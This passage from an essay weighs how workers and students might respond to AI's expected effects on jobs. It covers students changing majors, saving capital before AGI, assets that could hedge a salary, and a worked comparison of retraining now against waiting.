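Surveys of students' motives give limited evidence of whether AI is drawing them towards technology subjects or away from them. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) describes a poll in which 16% of students, and 25% of those in technology subjects, said they had changed their major because of AI's possible effects. If the poll sorted students by their current subject, some of that 25% may have moved into technology because of AI. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), an earlier study of secondary-school pupils in the Netherlands, found that 11% of the 80 pupils who answered the question were more inclined to study computing because of generative AI, while 10% were less inclined.

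The effects of AI and of a weak job market may be impossible to separate completely, because AI may have helped to weaken the market. A student who hears that last year's graduates can't find work will react the same way whether the cause was AI or high interest rates. Pierfrancesco Mei, the Goldman Sachs economist, notes that such adjustments have usually taken a few years and suggests that the attention paid to AI has made this one faster. The most plausible reading of these figures seems to be that poor prospects for beginners started the decline and fear of AI sped it up, though no study has shown this.

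Whether switching is worthwhile depends on what other students do. *Now it is a great time to study* (2026), an essay by a computer scientist, makes fun of the supposedly safe alternatives and argues for entering the field while others are leaving. The argument works if the number of graduates falls by more than the number of junior jobs. Suppose 100 graduates used to compete for 100 posts. If the number of graduates falls by 20% and the number of posts by 10%, 80 graduates compete for 90 posts and are better off than their predecessors. If the number of posts falls by 30% instead, they compete for 70 and are worse off. Most students who start in 2026 will graduate in 2030, so they have to guess what employers will want after four more years of progress in AI. Those who choose nursing face the more immediate problem of limited places on the programmes.

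### Building up capital before wages fall

About a week after the o3 announcement, the blogger L Rudolf L published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Rudolf L argues that money will matter more because AI makes capital a general substitute for labour, so owners of capital will be able to buy results without persuading anyone to help. Some people who expected AGI soon had assumed that money would stop mattering once it arrived.

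Money is not very good at buying talent today, because rich people and companies have trouble telling who is really good, and many of the best people want things other than money. That gives ambitious people who start with little a chance to beat established rivals. Labour is also everybody else's main source of leverage, since states and companies have a reason to treat people well while they need their work. If an investor can pay for thousands of copies of a first-rate machine, an outsider's talent and ambition add little. In his essay, Rudolf L fears a static society in which whoever was rich when AGI arrived stays on top. Many readers took the essay as advice to save, but he later added a note explaining that his main concern was that society would have less reason to care about people at all.

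Saving to spend after AGI has a serious weakness as a personal plan, because the money makes a large difference in only some possible futures. Savings are useless if AI causes a catastrophe or governments stop protecting property. If AGI creates enormous wealth and governments share it widely, a few thousand extra dollars hardly matter. Savings matter most if wages fall, property rights survive and governments share little. That future is plausible, but whichever future arrives, the saver will have given up things today, perhaps including time with small children that can't be recovered later.

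For most people, saving is a sensible way to get through a transition but a poor way to replace wages permanently. Someone who saves $10,000 a year for five years at a 5% return has about $55,000. Spending 4% of that each year provides $2,200. Replacing the $135,980 that the median American software developer earned in 2025 would take about $3.4 million. Even if the saver had bought shares that rose tenfold, they would provide only about $22,000 a year. But $55,000 could pay for retraining, or for a year or more without work.

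It is harder to say which assets would gain. Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, has favoured companies that supply chips, and expects interest rates to rise, which would reduce the value of long-term bonds. A bond that pays a single $100 in 20 years is worth about $55 at an interest rate of 3% and about $21 at 8%, so its owner would lose more than 60% if rates rose that far.

Shares in AI suppliers can hedge an office worker's salary, which electrical work on data centres cannot. If AI succeeds and depresses salaries, the shares will probably rise, and if it disappoints, the shares fall but the salary is safe. The hedge is imperfect because today's share prices already reflect high expectations, and competition could pass most of the gains to customers instead of shareholders. In Barnett's model, land is the scarce resource in the long run, which favours owning a home, since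 a home protects its owner from rising rents even if it never earns anything.

There is little direct evidence that people save differently because they expect AGI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) measures how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If investors had concluded that everyone would soon be much richer, they would have had less reason to save, and yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. This could mean that investors expected slower growth in consumption, or that they thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. The bond data don't show what households did, and most of those releases came before reasoning models.

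### Retraining now or waiting

Whether to retrain or stay put depends on timing. Suppose a professional with 15 working years left earns $100,000 a year. She could retrain for two years, earning $10,000 a year after fees, and then earn $70,000 a year in a trade. If she stays and the price of her work falls, her pay will drop to $40,000 a year. The table shows her total earnings over the 15 years, ignoring inflation, interest and taxes.

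| Choice | Pay falls after 3 years | Pay falls after 10 years | Pay never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay throughout | $780,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Retrain now | $930,000 | $930,000 | $930,000 |
| Stay, and retrain if pay falls | $1,020,000 | $1,230,000 | $1,500,000 |

Retraining now leaves her $150,000 better off than staying throughout if pay falls early, and $270,000 worse off if it falls late. She breaks even if pay falls after five and a half years. If those early and late falls are the only two possibilities she considers, she should be at least 64% sure of the early one before she retrains. If she has fewer than ten working years left, retraining now loses money even if pay falls after three years, because she has too little time to earn back the cost.

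She does better in every column by waiting and retraining only if her pay falls than by retraining now, because she collects the higher salary for as long as it lasts. The risk that others will crowd into the trade is a weaker reason to retrain early than it may seem, because crowding lowers pay for everyone in the trade, including those who arrived early.

The advantage of waiting disappears if she can't get a training place when she needs one. If everyone tries to retrain at once and she spends three years on a waiting list on $40,000 a year, her total in the first column drops to $930,000, the same as if she had retrained at the start. She also needs savings to wait. If her household needs $50,000 a year and she has only $10,000 a year during two years of training, she has to save the missing $80,000 while her pay is still high. The need to fund retraining is a stronger reason for a professional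 to save than the hope of living on dividends after AGI.

The comparison favours retraining by assuming that the trade pays $70,000 from the first day, whereas newcomers to most occupations start near the bottom of the pay scale. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) points out that many occupations require connections and tacit knowledge (know-how that people have but can't easily write down), and that workers lose these when technology forces them to switch. People who switch by choice also lose much of this advantage, unless they can take some of it with them, as Kuznietsov did. The comparison also assumes that robots won't affect the trade for 15 years.

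### The cost of a wrong forecast

If pay never falls, the professional who retrains at once gives up $570,000. Official projections and employers' plans suggest a real possibility that pay will not fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. SmarterArticles also cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, who expected AI to reduce their own staff by an average of only 0.7%. Neither forecast deserves much confidence over ten years, because the executives don't know what AI will be able to do in 2030, and nobody could have predicted the theorems of 2026 from the bureau's projection.

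Waiting can also be a mistake. Rahman Moyed finished a graphic design diploma in Ontario in 2024 and now does freelance web design and delivers food while he plans to become a handyman. "I regret doing this graphic-design course," he told The Globe and Mail. He is 25 and has little salary to give up, so he would lose far less by retraining than the professional in the table, and with four decades of work ahead, he has much longer to benefit. The same forecast can therefore justify a career change for a beginner but not for a 50-year-old in the same field.

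When many people act on a forecast that proves wrong, they can harm others as well as themselves. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice about radiologists, the American shortage would now be far worse and would take years to correct. Programming could face a similar shortage if students keep leaving and companies later find that they need more engineers who understand AI-written code. Those who stayed would then be very well paid. Those who left might want to return, but after several years away they wouldn't know the new tools or the current code, and employers could prefer people who had never stopped.
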